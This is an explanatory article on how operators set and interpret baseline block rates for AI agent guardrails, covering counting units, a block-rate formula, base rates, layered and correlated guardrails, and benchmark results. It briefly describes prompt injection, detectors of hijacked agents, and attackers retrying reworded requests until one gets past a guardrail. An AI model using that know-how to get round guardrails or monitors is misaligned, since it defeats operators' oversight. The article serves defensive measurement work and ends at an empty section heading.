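# Setting a baseline of normal blocked activity for an AI agent

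## What counts as blocked activity, and what a baseline of it is

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal in steps. It reads a request, calls tools such as a database, a mail server or a code interpreter, and reads the results, continuing until the task is finished. Companies that run agents usually add guardrails, which are checks outside the model that inspect a request, a tool call or a response and can stop it. Each stop is a block, and the block rate is the number of blocked items divided by the number checked. Operators watch this rate for signs of attack, misuse or a faulty guardrail. To interpret it, they need a baseline, which is a record of how much blocking is usual for that agent.

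Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends emails, and its dashboard shows "5% blocked". Nobody can tell from that figure alone whether it is good. It could be 5% of messages or 5% of conversations, and it could include both real attacks and harmless customers whose phrasing tripped a filter. It could have been the same every week since launch, or it could be five times last week's figure. Even if it never changes, most of the blocks could be mistakes.

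### Where a guardrail can act

Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building and running agents, lists four intervention points. At user input, the guardrail checks the prompt, such as an instruction from a customer of the shop to ignore the refund policy. At the tool call, it checks the action and data the agent proposes to send to a tool, such as a refund of €900 on a €90 order. At the tool response, it checks the content the tool returns. This content may include a prompt injection, which is text an attacker has planted in a web page, document or order note in the hope that the model will take it for an instruction. At the output, it checks the final answer before the customer sees it.

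A plain chatbot has only the input and output points. An agent also has the two tool points because it can change things. In Microsoft's example of a block there, an outside system detects that an agent is about to send an email that overshares information, and stops the email. In Foundry's guided set-up, as Microsoft describes it, the builder states whether the agent calls external tools, whether it can take consequential actions such as modifying records, and whether it writes or runs code. Each yes adds controls. The answers roughly describe the agent's risk profile, meaning what the agent can reach and change and how much harm a wrong action could do. They also determine how many checks each request passes through, so two agents with identical users can have different block rates from the first day.

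A low count at one of these points may only mean that no check ran there. In Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail. Microsoft gives the example of an agent whose guardrail checks for violent content at input and output but not in tool calls or tool responses. Foundry then doesn't scan tool calls or responses for violence, even if the model's guardrail would have. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for companies' model traffic, similarly warns customers that a guardrail with zero blocks may be misconfigured.

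### Blocks, and events that resemble them

A block stops an item, while a flag only records it. Model Armor is a Google service that screens prompts and responses. According to Google Cloud, its filters take no action on a request in inspect-only mode but stop it in inspect-and-block mode. Google Cloud's security tab for agents keeps separate counts of total interactions, flagged interactions (those that violated a configured policy) and blocked interactions. An agent in inspect-only mode can show hundreds of flagged interactions and no blocked ones. Netskope, a security vendor, similarly treats a high number of blocks relative to detections on its own dashboard as a sign that policies are enforcing and not merely monitoring. The ratio of blocks to flags therefore depends largely on settings and is of little use for judging user behavior.

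Vendors name these outcomes differently. TrueFoundry's "Total Flagged Requests" are requests that a guardrail blocked. Requests that Google would list as flagged but not blocked appear in TrueFoundry as "audit_mode_blocked", meaning that the guardrail would have stopped them if the operator had switched enforcement on. (Engineers also use the term "shadow mode" for running a guardrail without enforcement.) TrueFoundry also has a "mutated" outcome for requests that a guardrail altered, for instance by redacting personal data, and then let through. Because these requests were not stopped, they belong outside the block rate, though an operator may well want to chart them separately.

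A language model can also decline a request itself, with no guardrail involved. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows how easily such refusals can be confused with guardrail blocks. When a classifier, a separate model that sorts content into permitted and forbidden, stops one of Anthropic's Claude models mid-response, the software that made the request receives the stop reason "refusal", although this is effectively a guardrail block. When Claude itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, so a program that counts stop reasons misses it. Inputs that fail a validation check produce an error code, but the classifier's blocks come back as technically successful responses, so monitoring based only on error rates misses them. OpenAI uses the finish reason "content_filter" for content that its filters have removed.

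People also stop agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 3% of these prompts and 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Users may reject a plan just because they find it clumsy, so plan rejections don't measure the same thing as guardrail blocks. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of the decisions instead of the user, and its blocks count as guardrail blocks.

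Claude Code's logs mostly separate human decisions from automatic ones. Each decision on a tool call is logged with a source, and Anthropic documents these values: "user_reject" when the user chose "No", "user_abort" when the user dismissed the question, "config" for settings and rules, and "hook" for a script the operator has attached. But "config" also covers permission requests that failed for technical reasons. And in sessions without an interactive user, a call that matches a deny rule in someone's personal settings is logged as "user_reject", although no human looked at it. To get an accurate block rate, an operator has to separate these cases by hand. The rate's denominator should be all decisions, accepted and rejected, because rejected calls never produce a "tool result" entry.

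### The counting unit

Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 requests in a week, spread over 200 sessions (continuous conversations). Several checks run on each request, and over the week they return 30 blocking verdicts. Some requests trip more than one check, so the 30 verdicts fall on 20 requests, which come from 8 sessions.

| What the operator counts | Blocked | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
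| Checks | 30 | not stated | 30 blocks |
| Requests | 20 | 1,000 | 2% request block rate |
| Sessions | 8 | 200 | 4% session block rate |

All of these are correct. Someone who divides the 30 blocks by the 1,000 requests gets 3%, but this is the average number of blocks per hundred requests, not a share of anything. The same mistake is easy to make with Future AGI's monitoring dashboard. According to the company's guide, *Review guardrail activity*, the headline figure "Blocked" counts checks, so a request with two blocking checks counts twice. The "Trigger Rate" beside it is a percentage of requests, and it includes requests where a check only warned.

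The session block rate also depends on how long sessions are. The shop's sessions average 5 requests. If each request had an independent 2% chance of being blocked, the share of sessions with at least one block would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. At 10 requests per session, it would be about 18%, even though the guardrail blocked the same share of requests. The rate in the example is only 4% because the blocks are clustered, and a few sessions have several blocks each. The cause could be one determined attacker or one customer who keeps rewording a legitimate question, so it is useful for an operator to check which.

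Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for companies to build their own agents, shows figures for blocked messages and blocked sessions on one screen. The sample dashboard in Microsoft's *Agent runtime protection status* has a chart of reasons for blocks, with 496 blocked messages in seven days. Potential threats make up 79.6% of them, and direct prompt attacks alone about 60% of the total. These percentages are shares of the blocked messages, not of all messages, and the chart does not show how many messages got through. A trend line beside the chart shows the session block rate, which is the share of all sessions in which a guardrail blocked a prompt. This rate can't be calculated from the message count, or the count from the rate, since 496 messages could come from 496 sessions or from a few dozen. The accompanying text mistakenly describes the session line's peak on May 23 as a peak in the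 rate of message blocking.

Besides threats and content moderation, Copilot Studio reports violations of policies that an administrator has set. For instance, an agent might use a connector that the organisation's data policy forbids, which is a fault in how somebody built the agent. Each category has its own trend line, so a session with blocks in two categories would raise both, and adding the lines together would count that session twice.

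Google Cloud defines Model Armor's total as the number of prompts and responses the service analysed, so an ordinary exchange counts as two interactions. If all 20 blocks in the shop's week hit the prompt, before the model had answered, there would be 1,000 prompts and 980 responses. The block rate would then be about 1%, compared with 2% when counting requests. The dashboard can filter for prompts or responses alone, and filtering for prompts gives 2% again. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* describes metrics that count calls to the guardrail service and calls in which a guardrail intervened. The number of calls per request depends on how the developer has set up the application.

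Unlike most chatbots, agents retry after a block, so a single task can add many blocks to the log. When the auto-mode classifier in Claude Code blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the same job, and that attempt can be blocked too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code hands approvals back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, finds a classifier denial in about 10% of its sessions, but this is a rate per session and can't be compared directly with a rate per tool call. Anthropic also says that an application will keep getting refusals if it continues a conversation after a classifier's refusal without removing or rewording the turn that triggered it.

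### Baseline, normal and healthy

NIST, the US standards agency, defines baselining in computer security as monitoring resources to find their typical patterns of use, so that significant deviations can be detected. For a guardrail, the baseline is the level and ordinary variation of one agent's block rate over a stated period and under a stated configuration. The variation matters as much as the level. A day at 7% is unremarkable if the shop's daily rate varies between 1% and 9%, but it deserves a look if the rate has stayed between 4.8% and 5.2% for two months.

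The definition includes "configuration" because a software update can change the numbers even when everyone behaves as before. Anthropic notes that Claude Code logged a failed permission request as a rejection by the user before version 2.1.216, and has logged it as an automatic decision since then. A company with many such failures would see a lasting fall in human rejections and a lasting rise in automatic ones after upgrading. A lasting change in the block rate, as opposed to a short spike, is called drift, and in this case the only cause would be the change in logging.

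A baseline describes what is usual. To judge whether the usual is good, we need four more quantities, which we can get from the shop's week. Suppose staff read all 1,000 requests, judge each against the shop's policy, and find 10 that the guardrail should have blocked. The guardrail blocked 20 requests, of which 8 were among those 10 and the other 12 were legitimate.

The should-block share is the fraction of traffic that the guardrail ought to stop under the operator's policy, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The detection rate is the fraction of those items that it does stop: 8 in 10, or 80%. The false-block rate is the fraction of legitimate items that it stops, 12 in 990, or about 1.2%. Precision is the fraction of blocks that were correct, 8 in 20, or 40%. The last two are easy to confuse. Only about one legitimate request in eighty ran into the guardrail, and yet most of what the guardrail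 blocked was legitimate, because there were so many more legitimate requests to begin with. (How these quantities combine into a block rate is a matter of simple arithmetic, which comes next.)

Dashboards rarely contain all four, because someone has to judge the items. Future AGI lets reviewers mark a guardrail's verdict as correct, a false positive, a false negative or unsure, and calculates the accuracy of each check from those marks. An operator can use them to estimate precision. The detection rate is harder to estimate because reviewers can only give feedback on checks that fired, so they can't mark a harmful request that passed every check.

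A block rate is normal if it is usual for this agent, and healthy if few harmful items pass and few legitimate ones are blocked. If the shop's 2% recurs every week, it is normal, but it is not healthy, because 12 of the 20 blocks each week hit customers who did nothing wrong. A second shop that also blocks 2% of 1,000 requests every week would have the same flat line on a chart of block rates, even if all 20 blocks were correct, giving it perfect precision, and it missed 40 of the 60 requests it should have blocked.

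Anthropic reports that 10% of sessions at Gusto had a denial, and offers this as evidence that auto mode blocks what it should without slowing down legitimate tasks. The figure alone doesn't show that, because the denials could be false blocks as easily as correct ones. Anthropic is more careful in interpreting the 97% approval rate for permission prompts, which it takes as a sign that many users approve them without reading. A 3% rejection rate may be normal for these prompts even if they provide very little protection.

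The shop at 5% could settle the matter mostly by reading conversations. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* advises operators to run a set of known safe queries to check that none triggers a block, and to measure the false-positive rate on typical user traffic. These checks help find wrongly blocked customers. To find the attacks that got through, someone has to read conversations that the guardrail let pass, or send it harmful requests on purpose and count how many it stops.

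## How traffic and guardrail errors together produce a block rate

Every block is either correct or false, and a block rate counts both. In the shop's week, there were 8 correct blocks and 12 false ones, for a total of 20 blocks in 1,000 requests, or 2%.

For any agent, write π for the should-block share, s for the detection rate, f for the false-block rate and b for the block rate. Correct blocks are then a fraction πs of all traffic. Legitimate items make up 1 − π of the traffic and the guardrail stops a fraction f of them, so false blocks are (1 − π)f of all traffic. Adding the two gives

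b = πs + (1 − π)f

and precision is πs / b. The formula is exact as long as all the numbers describe the same items over the same period. A detection rate per request, for instance, can't go into it alongside a block rate per session.

The formula is often easier to reason about when rearranged as b = f + π(s − f). With no should-block traffic, π is zero and the block rate equals f. The block rate then rises linearly with π. If s = 90% and f = 1%, an agent that receives no should-block traffic still has a block rate of 1%, and each percentage point of should-block traffic adds 0.89 points.

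### Three agents with the same guardrail

Suppose a company buys one guardrail, with s = 90% and f = 1%, and puts it in front of three agents. (All the numbers here are invented.) The first agent finds documents for employees, who rarely ask for anything forbidden, so π is 0.1%. The second answers the public's support questions, and enough people try to trick it that π is 5%. The third is also public but only books appointments, and its policy is to reject everything off-topic. People keep asking it for recipes and help with homework, so π is 20%. For every 10,000 requests, the formula gives:

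| Agent | π | Correct blocks | False blocks | Missed | Block rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal document assistant | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 1 | 1.1% | 8% |
| Public support agent | 5% | 450 | 95 | 50 | 5.45% | 83% |
| Narrow booking agent | 20% | 1,800 | 80 | 200 | 18.8% | 96% |

The highest block rate is about 17 times the lowest, even though the guardrail is identical. The booking agent has the highest rate but the fewest false blocks, because it receives the fewest legitimate requests. It also has the most misses. Someone comparing the three dashboards could still mistake its high block rate for a sign of an oversensitive guardrail. The document assistant has the lowest block rate, but more than nine in ten of its blocks stopped employees from doing legitimate work.

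The document assistant's low precision is an example of the base-rate problem. People tend to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and overlook how rare its target is. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), analyzed this problem for systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a site with a few dozen users that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each touching about 10 records. He grouped the records into events of 10, which gives 100,000 events a day, 2 of them intrusions.

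If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless events, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real. Missing some intrusions changes this share much less. A detector that catches 70% of intrusions at the lower false-alarm rate still has 58% real alarms. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do. He also expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore all alarms.

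The same reasoning applies to agents. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that look for signs of hijacking in records of an agent's tool calls. They calculated that if 2% of sessions were attacks, one of these detectors would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. A false alert wastes an analyst's time, but a false block stops a user's work, possibly without anybody at the company noticing.

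### How purpose, users and risk enter the formula

An agent's purpose determines what its policy forbids, and therefore which requests count towards π. Suppose 20% of the booking agent's traffic should be blocked, and off-topic questions account for 19 of those 20 percentage points. If the owner decides to allow off-topic questions, the block rate falls from 18.8% to about 1.9% once the guardrail follows the new policy, even though users haven't changed their behavior.

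The user population determines how often forbidden requests arrive. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that if hackers are a small proportion of users, an alarm may be weak evidence that a given user is a hacker, even when the detector is good. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models predict harmful behavior, gives a rough idea of chat traffic. It uses a malicious share of 8%, based on work from 2023 and 2024. In its example, 44% of flagged queries are malicious, which is what s = 90% and f = 10% would give.

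Users also affect f, because some legitimate requests look more like attacks than others. A security team that asks an agent about malware will trip more filters than a sales team that asks about prices. Abbasi and colleagues varied the proportion of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, and this alone moved the detector's precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. So f is an average over many kinds of legitimate traffic, and it can change when a new group of customers arrives, even if nobody changes the guardrail.

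An agent's risk profile affects how strict its operator wants the guardrail to be. Many guardrails give each item a risk score and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful items and more legitimate ones, so s and f rise together. Axelsson points out that a detector that flags everything has detection and false-alarm rates of 100%, and one that flags nothing has rates of zero.

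Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) go further in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, arguing that letting less harm through always reduces usefulness or convenience. (They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails.) That seems too strong as a general rule, since a better-designed guardrail can improve both safety and usefulness, but it is usually right for a single guardrail with an adjustable threshold. The effect can be large. In *Parallax* (2026), a security system for agents blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration and 18 of 50 in its strictest.

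Suppose a stricter setting for the support agent raises s from 90% to 97% and f from 1% to 4%. For every 10,000 requests, the guardrail now blocks 35 more harmful ones and 285 more legitimate ones, and the block rate rises from 5.45% to 8.65%. Blocking that many more legitimate requests isn't worthwhile if the agent can only look up opening hours. It may be if the agent can issue refunds or delete records, so a high block rate on a risky agent can be deliberate.

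The block rate also depends on where the guardrail acts. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests guardrails for agents that act in a physical environment. The same guardrail had a false-alarm rate of 2.68% when it checked what the agent perceived and 18.39% when it checked the agent's plan. Moving a check could therefore change an agent's block rate as much as a change in its users could.

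### Why the rate alone does not reveal its cause

The support agent's 5.45% came from π = 5% and f = 1%. If the document assistant, where π is only 0.1%, had a badly tuned guardrail with f at about 5.4%, its block rate would also be 5.45%, so the two agents would look the same on a chart of block rates. But for every 10,000 requests, the document assistant's guardrail would make 9 correct blocks and about 536 false ones. Fewer than 2% of its blocks would be correct, compared with 83% for the support agent.

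The formula has one known quantity, b, and three unknown ones, so many combinations of the unknowns give the same block rate. A change in the rate is ambiguous too. If the support agent's rate rises from 5.45% to 6.34%, harmful requests may have increased from 5% to 6% of traffic, or the false-block rate may have nearly doubled, from 1% to 1.9%. The operator should look into who is sending the harmful requests in the first case and repair the guardrail in the second.

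The block rate does set some limits. If an agent has a 1.1% block rate, false blocks affect at most 1.1% of its traffic. If the operator knows that s is 90%, π is at most b / s, which is about 6.1% for the support agent. But if s is unknown, the block rate puts no useful limit on how much harm gets through, because a low rate could mean that an agent receives almost no attacks or that its guardrail misses almost all of them.

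### Working back to the should-block share

An operator who knows s and f can solve the formula for π:

π = (b − f) / (s − f)

For the support agent, this is (5.45% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 5%. The correction comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and gave the adjustment. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the same formula for language models that grade other models' output.

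*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, gives an example with rapid HIV tests. Of 225 pregnant women and girls in a survey in East Africa, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. An earlier study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave a false positive for 3.1% of uninfected people. The corrected estimate is (5.3% − 3.1%) / (94.1% − 3.1%), or 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. However, the false-positive rate came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. Mostly because that sample was so small, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself.

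Agents that face few attacks have the same difficulty, because f is then close to b and the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The document assistant's block rate is 1.09%, and with the true f of 1.0%, the correction gives the true π of 0.1%. If the operator estimates f at 0.9%, the answer doubles to 0.2%, and at 1.1% it is slightly below zero, which is impossible. The company would have to review about 38,000 legitimate requests to estimate an f of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had this problem when it used a judge model to estimate how often language models recommended movies that were not in the catalog, and then corrected those rates for the judge's mistakes. One of the two accuracy figures it needed was based on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

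The correction is also unstable when s and f are close, because it then divides by a very small number. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the margin of error can then grow sharply. If s and f are equal, the guardrail blocks harmful and legitimate items equally often, and the block rate contains no information about π.

A less visible failure occurs when s and f come from different traffic than b. Test sets often contain unusually difficult attacks, or harmless requests designed to look suspicious. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) measured a guardrail on a deliberately difficult set and cautions against treating the resulting precision and detection rate as figures for real traffic. Even a small change in the agent can invalidate old measurements. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools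 one of their detectors had learned from, so that every tool looked new, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% at the same threshold. Giving an agent a batch of new tools could have a similar effect.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) applies the correction to an agent that takes food and drink orders. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic quality gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. When b is zero, the correction can only give zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate. For a hypothetical gate that reports failures 10% of the time, the paper gets estimates between 29% and 56%. It presents these as a rough illustration, because nobody had measured the gate's false-positive rate and the detection rate was based on recurring patterns of defects, not individual turns.

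### Several guardrails in a row

An agent often has several guardrails, and a legitimate request succeeds only if all of them let it through. *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide by Bhavsar published by the software company Splunk, gives the example of five guardrails that each pass 90% of legitimate traffic. Together they pass 0.9⁵, or 59%, and block the other 41%. This calculation assumes that the guardrails' errors are independent, which the guide doesn't mention. The guide recommends keeping the combined false-block rate below 2%, which leaves about 0.4% for each of five independent guardrails. Two independent guardrails like the invented company's, each with f = 1%, would only just meet that target, and five would block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

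A harmful request is missed only if it gets past every guardrail, so if two guardrails each miss 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. Adding a guardrail therefore raises the chain's detection rate as well as its false-block rate, much as a stricter threshold does for one guardrail.

Guardrails often make the same mistakes. If five guardrails each block 10% of legitimate traffic, they block 10% in total when they all block the same requests and 50% when no two block the same one. The 41% figure, which assumes independent errors, falls within that range. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different checks miss the same actions, using 1,119 labelled agent actions. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have stopped. If their misses were independent, about 1.1% of those actions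 would have got past both, but 5.2% did. When a set of fixed rules was paired with one of the judges, 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. So a second judge may add less protection than multiplying the miss rates suggests, at least if it resembles the first.

Predicting a chain's behavior from separate tests of each guardrail is also risky. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, estimated from such tests that a chain of seven safeguards would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but the assembled chain refused 83%. Some safeguards alter the prompt, so later ones receive different text than they did in the separate tests.

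The order of the guardrails affects their individual block rates even when their errors are independent. Suppose the support agent gets a second guardrail with the same s and f as the first. Of 10,000 requests, the first guardrail passes 9,455, of which 50 are harmful. The second blocks 45 of those 50 and 94 legitimate requests. Its block rate is 1.5% and its precision is 32%, compared with 5.45% and 83% for the first. The second guardrail's figures are lower because the first has already removed most of the harmful requests, though an operator might take them as a sign that the second guardrail is worse.

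### Long sessions and retries

The calculation for the shop's sessions works for any length. If each item is blocked independently with probability b, a session of n items contains at least one block with probability 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. For the support agent, with b = 5.45%, this is 43% for 10 requests and 67% for 20. Even in a harmless session of 50 tool calls, a guardrail that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate calls has about a 40% chance of blocking at least one. Agents that work on long tasks will therefore have high session block rates even with a fairly accurate guardrail.

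The formula also gives a rough idea of how widely per-call rates can vary for the same session rate. Gusto's rate of about 10% of sessions would correspond to about 1% of tool calls if each session had 10 calls, and to about 0.1% if each had 100.

Real sessions rarely fit this formula, because harmful requests cluster in particular sessions. Suppose 5% of the support agent's sessions come from attackers who send 10 forbidden requests each, and the other 95% contain 10 legitimate requests each. The request block rate is still 5.45%. Nearly every attacker's session has a block, and so do 9.6% of the legitimate ones. The session block rate is therefore about 14%, compared with the 43% the formula gives.

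When one event makes others in the same session more likely, the true figure is generally lower than the formula's. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves that the formula is an upper limit for a broad class of such cases. In its example, two steps each have a 5% chance of an error. The chance of at least one error would be 9.75% if the steps were independent, but it is 8.33% with the correlation the paper measured.

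Retries, by contrast, can raise the block rate without affecting more tasks. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 legitimate tool calls and the guardrail wrongly blocks 10 of them. The agent tries each blocked call twice more in slightly different words, and those attempts are blocked too. The log now shows 30 blocks in 1,020 calls, so the block rate has risen from 1% to 2.9%. The session block rate stays the same because those sessions already contained a block. A company could see this jump after switching to a more persistent model, even if its users and guardrail haven't changed.

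The multiplication for chains of guardrails also assumes one attempt per request, so retries make it inaccurate. If a legitimate user rewords a blocked question and it goes through, the chain has only delayed them. Attackers can reword their requests too. If a guardrail stops 90% of harmful requests and its decisions are independent, an attacker who sends 10 versions has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The log will usually contain several correct blocks before that happens, so the detection rate per request may look high even though the attack succeeded.

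### Finding the real values

The values of π, s and f must be measured or assumed. Axelsson had to assume his, and he called the probabilities in his calculation "subjective". For an agent, f is usually the easiest to measure because legitimate traffic is plentiful, although somebody still has to read it and decide what was legitimate. A small π is much harder to measure directly. If staff at the document assistant's company read 1,000 randomly chosen requests, they would find, on average, one that the guardrail ought to block, and there is a 37% chance that they would find none.

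The detection rate is even harder to measure, because it depends on attacks that nobody may have noticed. It also averages over very different kinds of forbidden request. Suppose 1,990 of the booking agent's 2,000 should-block requests are off-topic questions and 10 are serious attacks. If the guardrail goes from stopping 9 of the 10 attacks to stopping none, the overall detection rate falls only from 90% to 89.55%, and the block rate from 18.8% to 18.71%.

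## What controlled tests show about block rates

In a controlled test, testers label each item in advance as one the guardrail should or should not block, then run the guardrail and count its mistakes. This gives the detection rate s and the false-block rate f directly, which live traffic rarely does. The should-block share π is also known exactly, but only because the testers chose it.

### Purpose decides which blocks are correct

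In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail that Uber uses for customer-facing agents. A language model receives a description of the agent's purpose along with each user message, and later with each answer before the agent sends it, and outputs "allow" or "block". To test the guardrail, the researchers built PAGE, a benchmark of 2,180 labelled messages for four agents. One manages email, calendars and files, and the others handle Slack messages, bank payments and travel bookings. These roles, which the paper calls personas, come from AgentDojo, an older benchmark for attacks on agents.

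The team created 288 of the messages by taking a legitimate request to one agent and addressing it to another. For example, the travel agent should accept a request for a hotel near the station, but the banking agent's guardrail should block it. The request is harmless and worded identically in both cases, so a guardrail that only detects harmful text cannot judge it correctly for both agents.

Even with the purpose settled, some labels depend on policy. PAGE has 180 mixed messages, which combine a legitimate request with a forbidden one, such as a hotel booking followed by an instruction to send the itinerary to a stranger. The guardrail blocked 92% of them. The same decisions give a false-block rate on the whole test of 3.6% if the policy is to block mixed messages, and 17.1% if the policy is to let them through for the sake of the legitimate request.

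### Five block rates on identical traffic

Pal and colleagues ran five versions of the guardrail on 2,000 messages, leaving out the mixed ones. A perfect guardrail would have blocked 996 of the 2,000, or 49.8%. The generic judge had only a general description of the agent. The allowlist version also had a list of permitted requests and answers, which the team rewrote for the third version after studying the mistakes. The blocklist version had a list of forbidden requests instead, and the last version had both lists. The block rates below come from the paper's counts of correct and false blocks for each version. The last column uses the same s and f to calculate the block rate for an imaginary agent with π = 5%.

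| Version | Detection rate | False-block rate | Block rate in the test | Block rate at π = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic judge | 75.0% | 3.7% | 39.2% | 7.3% |
| First allowlist | 90.1% | 3.7% | 46.7% | 8.0% |
| Refined allowlist | 95.3% | 3.6% | 49.3% | 8.2% |
| Blocklist alone | 51.0% | 8.7% | 29.8% | 10.8% |
| Both lists | 98.0% | 8.2% | 52.9% | 12.7% |

On identical traffic, the block rate ranges from about 30% to 53%. The rates are this high because the guardrail should block half of the test messages. They don't indicate Uber's block rate in production.

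The ranking of the versions by block rate also depends on the traffic mix. The blocklist alone has the lowest block rate in the test because it misses almost half of what it should stop. At π = 5% it has the second highest, because nearly all the traffic is legitimate and its high false-block rate matters more. An operator who chose the blocklist because it blocked least in the test would then get more blocks than with either allowlist, and fewer than a quarter of those blocks would be correct.

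Most of the differences in detection come from off-topic requests. The generic judge caught 92.6% of the attacks but only 57.3% of the off-topic messages. The blocklist caught 87.2% and 14.5%, and the refined allowlist caught 97.0% and 93.5%. Adding the blocklist to the refined allowlist caught 27 more forbidden messages but also blocked 46 more legitimate ones.

The refined allowlist blocked 49.3% of messages, close to the 49.8% that should have been blocked. This is partly luck, since the guardrail missed 47 messages and wrongly blocked 36, and these errors nearly cancel out. A matching block rate therefore doesn't prove that the guardrail blocks the right messages.

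The test has two weaknesses. First, the team rewrote the allowlist after looking at its mistakes on PAGE, so the improvement could have been specific to those messages. When they refined the list on one part of the data and scored it on another, accuracy still rose from 92.4% to 96.0%. The second weakness, which is harder to remove, is that PAGE's labels come from the same allowlist that the guardrail receives. The test therefore measures how well the guardrail follows the list, not whether the list fits what customers need. If the travel agent's list left out questions about visas, the test would count blocking them as correct.

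The false-block rate also varied between agents. With the refined allowlist, it was 0.8% for the travel agent and 6.4% for the banking agent. If the legitimate messages were spread evenly, with roughly 250 per agent, that is about 2 wrong blocks for the travel agent and 16 for the banking agent. These counts are small, but they suggest that a company shouldn't assume the same f for all its agents just because they share a guardrail.

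### Changing the model behind the guardrail

Uber's team also compared five language models as the classifier, using legitimate queries to one of its production agents alongside off-topic queries and attacks. Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest, approved 67% of a random sample of legitimate queries and 49% of the most frequent ones. Qwen2.5-7B approved between 77% and 84% of legitimate queries, depending on the sample, and Qwen3-8B between 85% and 93%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Uber deployed, approved 99% to 100%.

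The deployed model approved 15% of attacks, compared with 7% for Qwen3-8B and for the larger Qwen3-VL-30B, which also approved at least 96% of legitimate queries. But Qwen3-VL-30B took 150 milliseconds for a typical decision. Uber wanted the guardrail to stay below 100 milliseconds, so the speed requirement helped determine how many attacks get through.

The comparison means that the classifier model is part of the configuration that an operator's block rate baseline depends on. Replacing Qwen2.5-3B with the deployed model would cut false blocks on the random sample from 33% to 1%, even if the users stayed the same. If most of the traffic were legitimate, the overall block rate would fall by almost as much, and the old baseline would be useless.

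### False blocks depend on the subject

*Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports false blocks on six ordinary benchmarks. Teams of AI agents worked on harmless exam questions, mathematics and programming tasks, so any block by a guardrail counted as false. The table compares three guardrails: a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, a self-check in which a model reasons step by step, and FGLGuard, the researchers' own detector.

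| Tasks | Judge | Self-check | FGLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 17.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 22.9% | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 42.9% | 28.6% | 0.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 51.0% | 22.5% | 3.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 51.8% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 53.6% | 3.6% | 2.1% |

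The judge's false-block rate tripled between the first row and the last. The guardrails also did worst on different subjects. The self-check blocked 29% of the AIME tasks but less than 4% of the MMLU-Pro tasks, where the judge did worst. The blocks also reduced the share of problems the agents solved, which fell from 67% to 43% on LiveCodeBench with the judge in place.

These rates don't apply to a shop or a bank, whose customers rarely send an agent exam questions. But they show how widely f can vary with the subject of legitimate traffic.

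FGLGuard's low rates come largely from how Yu and colleagues set its threshold. They first ran it on harmless tasks and chose a threshold that blocked at most 5% of them. The limit held on new tasks of the same kinds. The judge and the self-check output only yes or no, so neither had a threshold to adjust.

A fourth guardrail, the content filter Qwen3Guard-8B, blocked nothing on any of the six benchmarks, but Yu and colleagues report that it also caught almost none of the risks specific to agents. Its scores did little better than chance at separating unsafe from safe sessions on one set, and slightly worse than chance on another.

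### Detection depends on the attack

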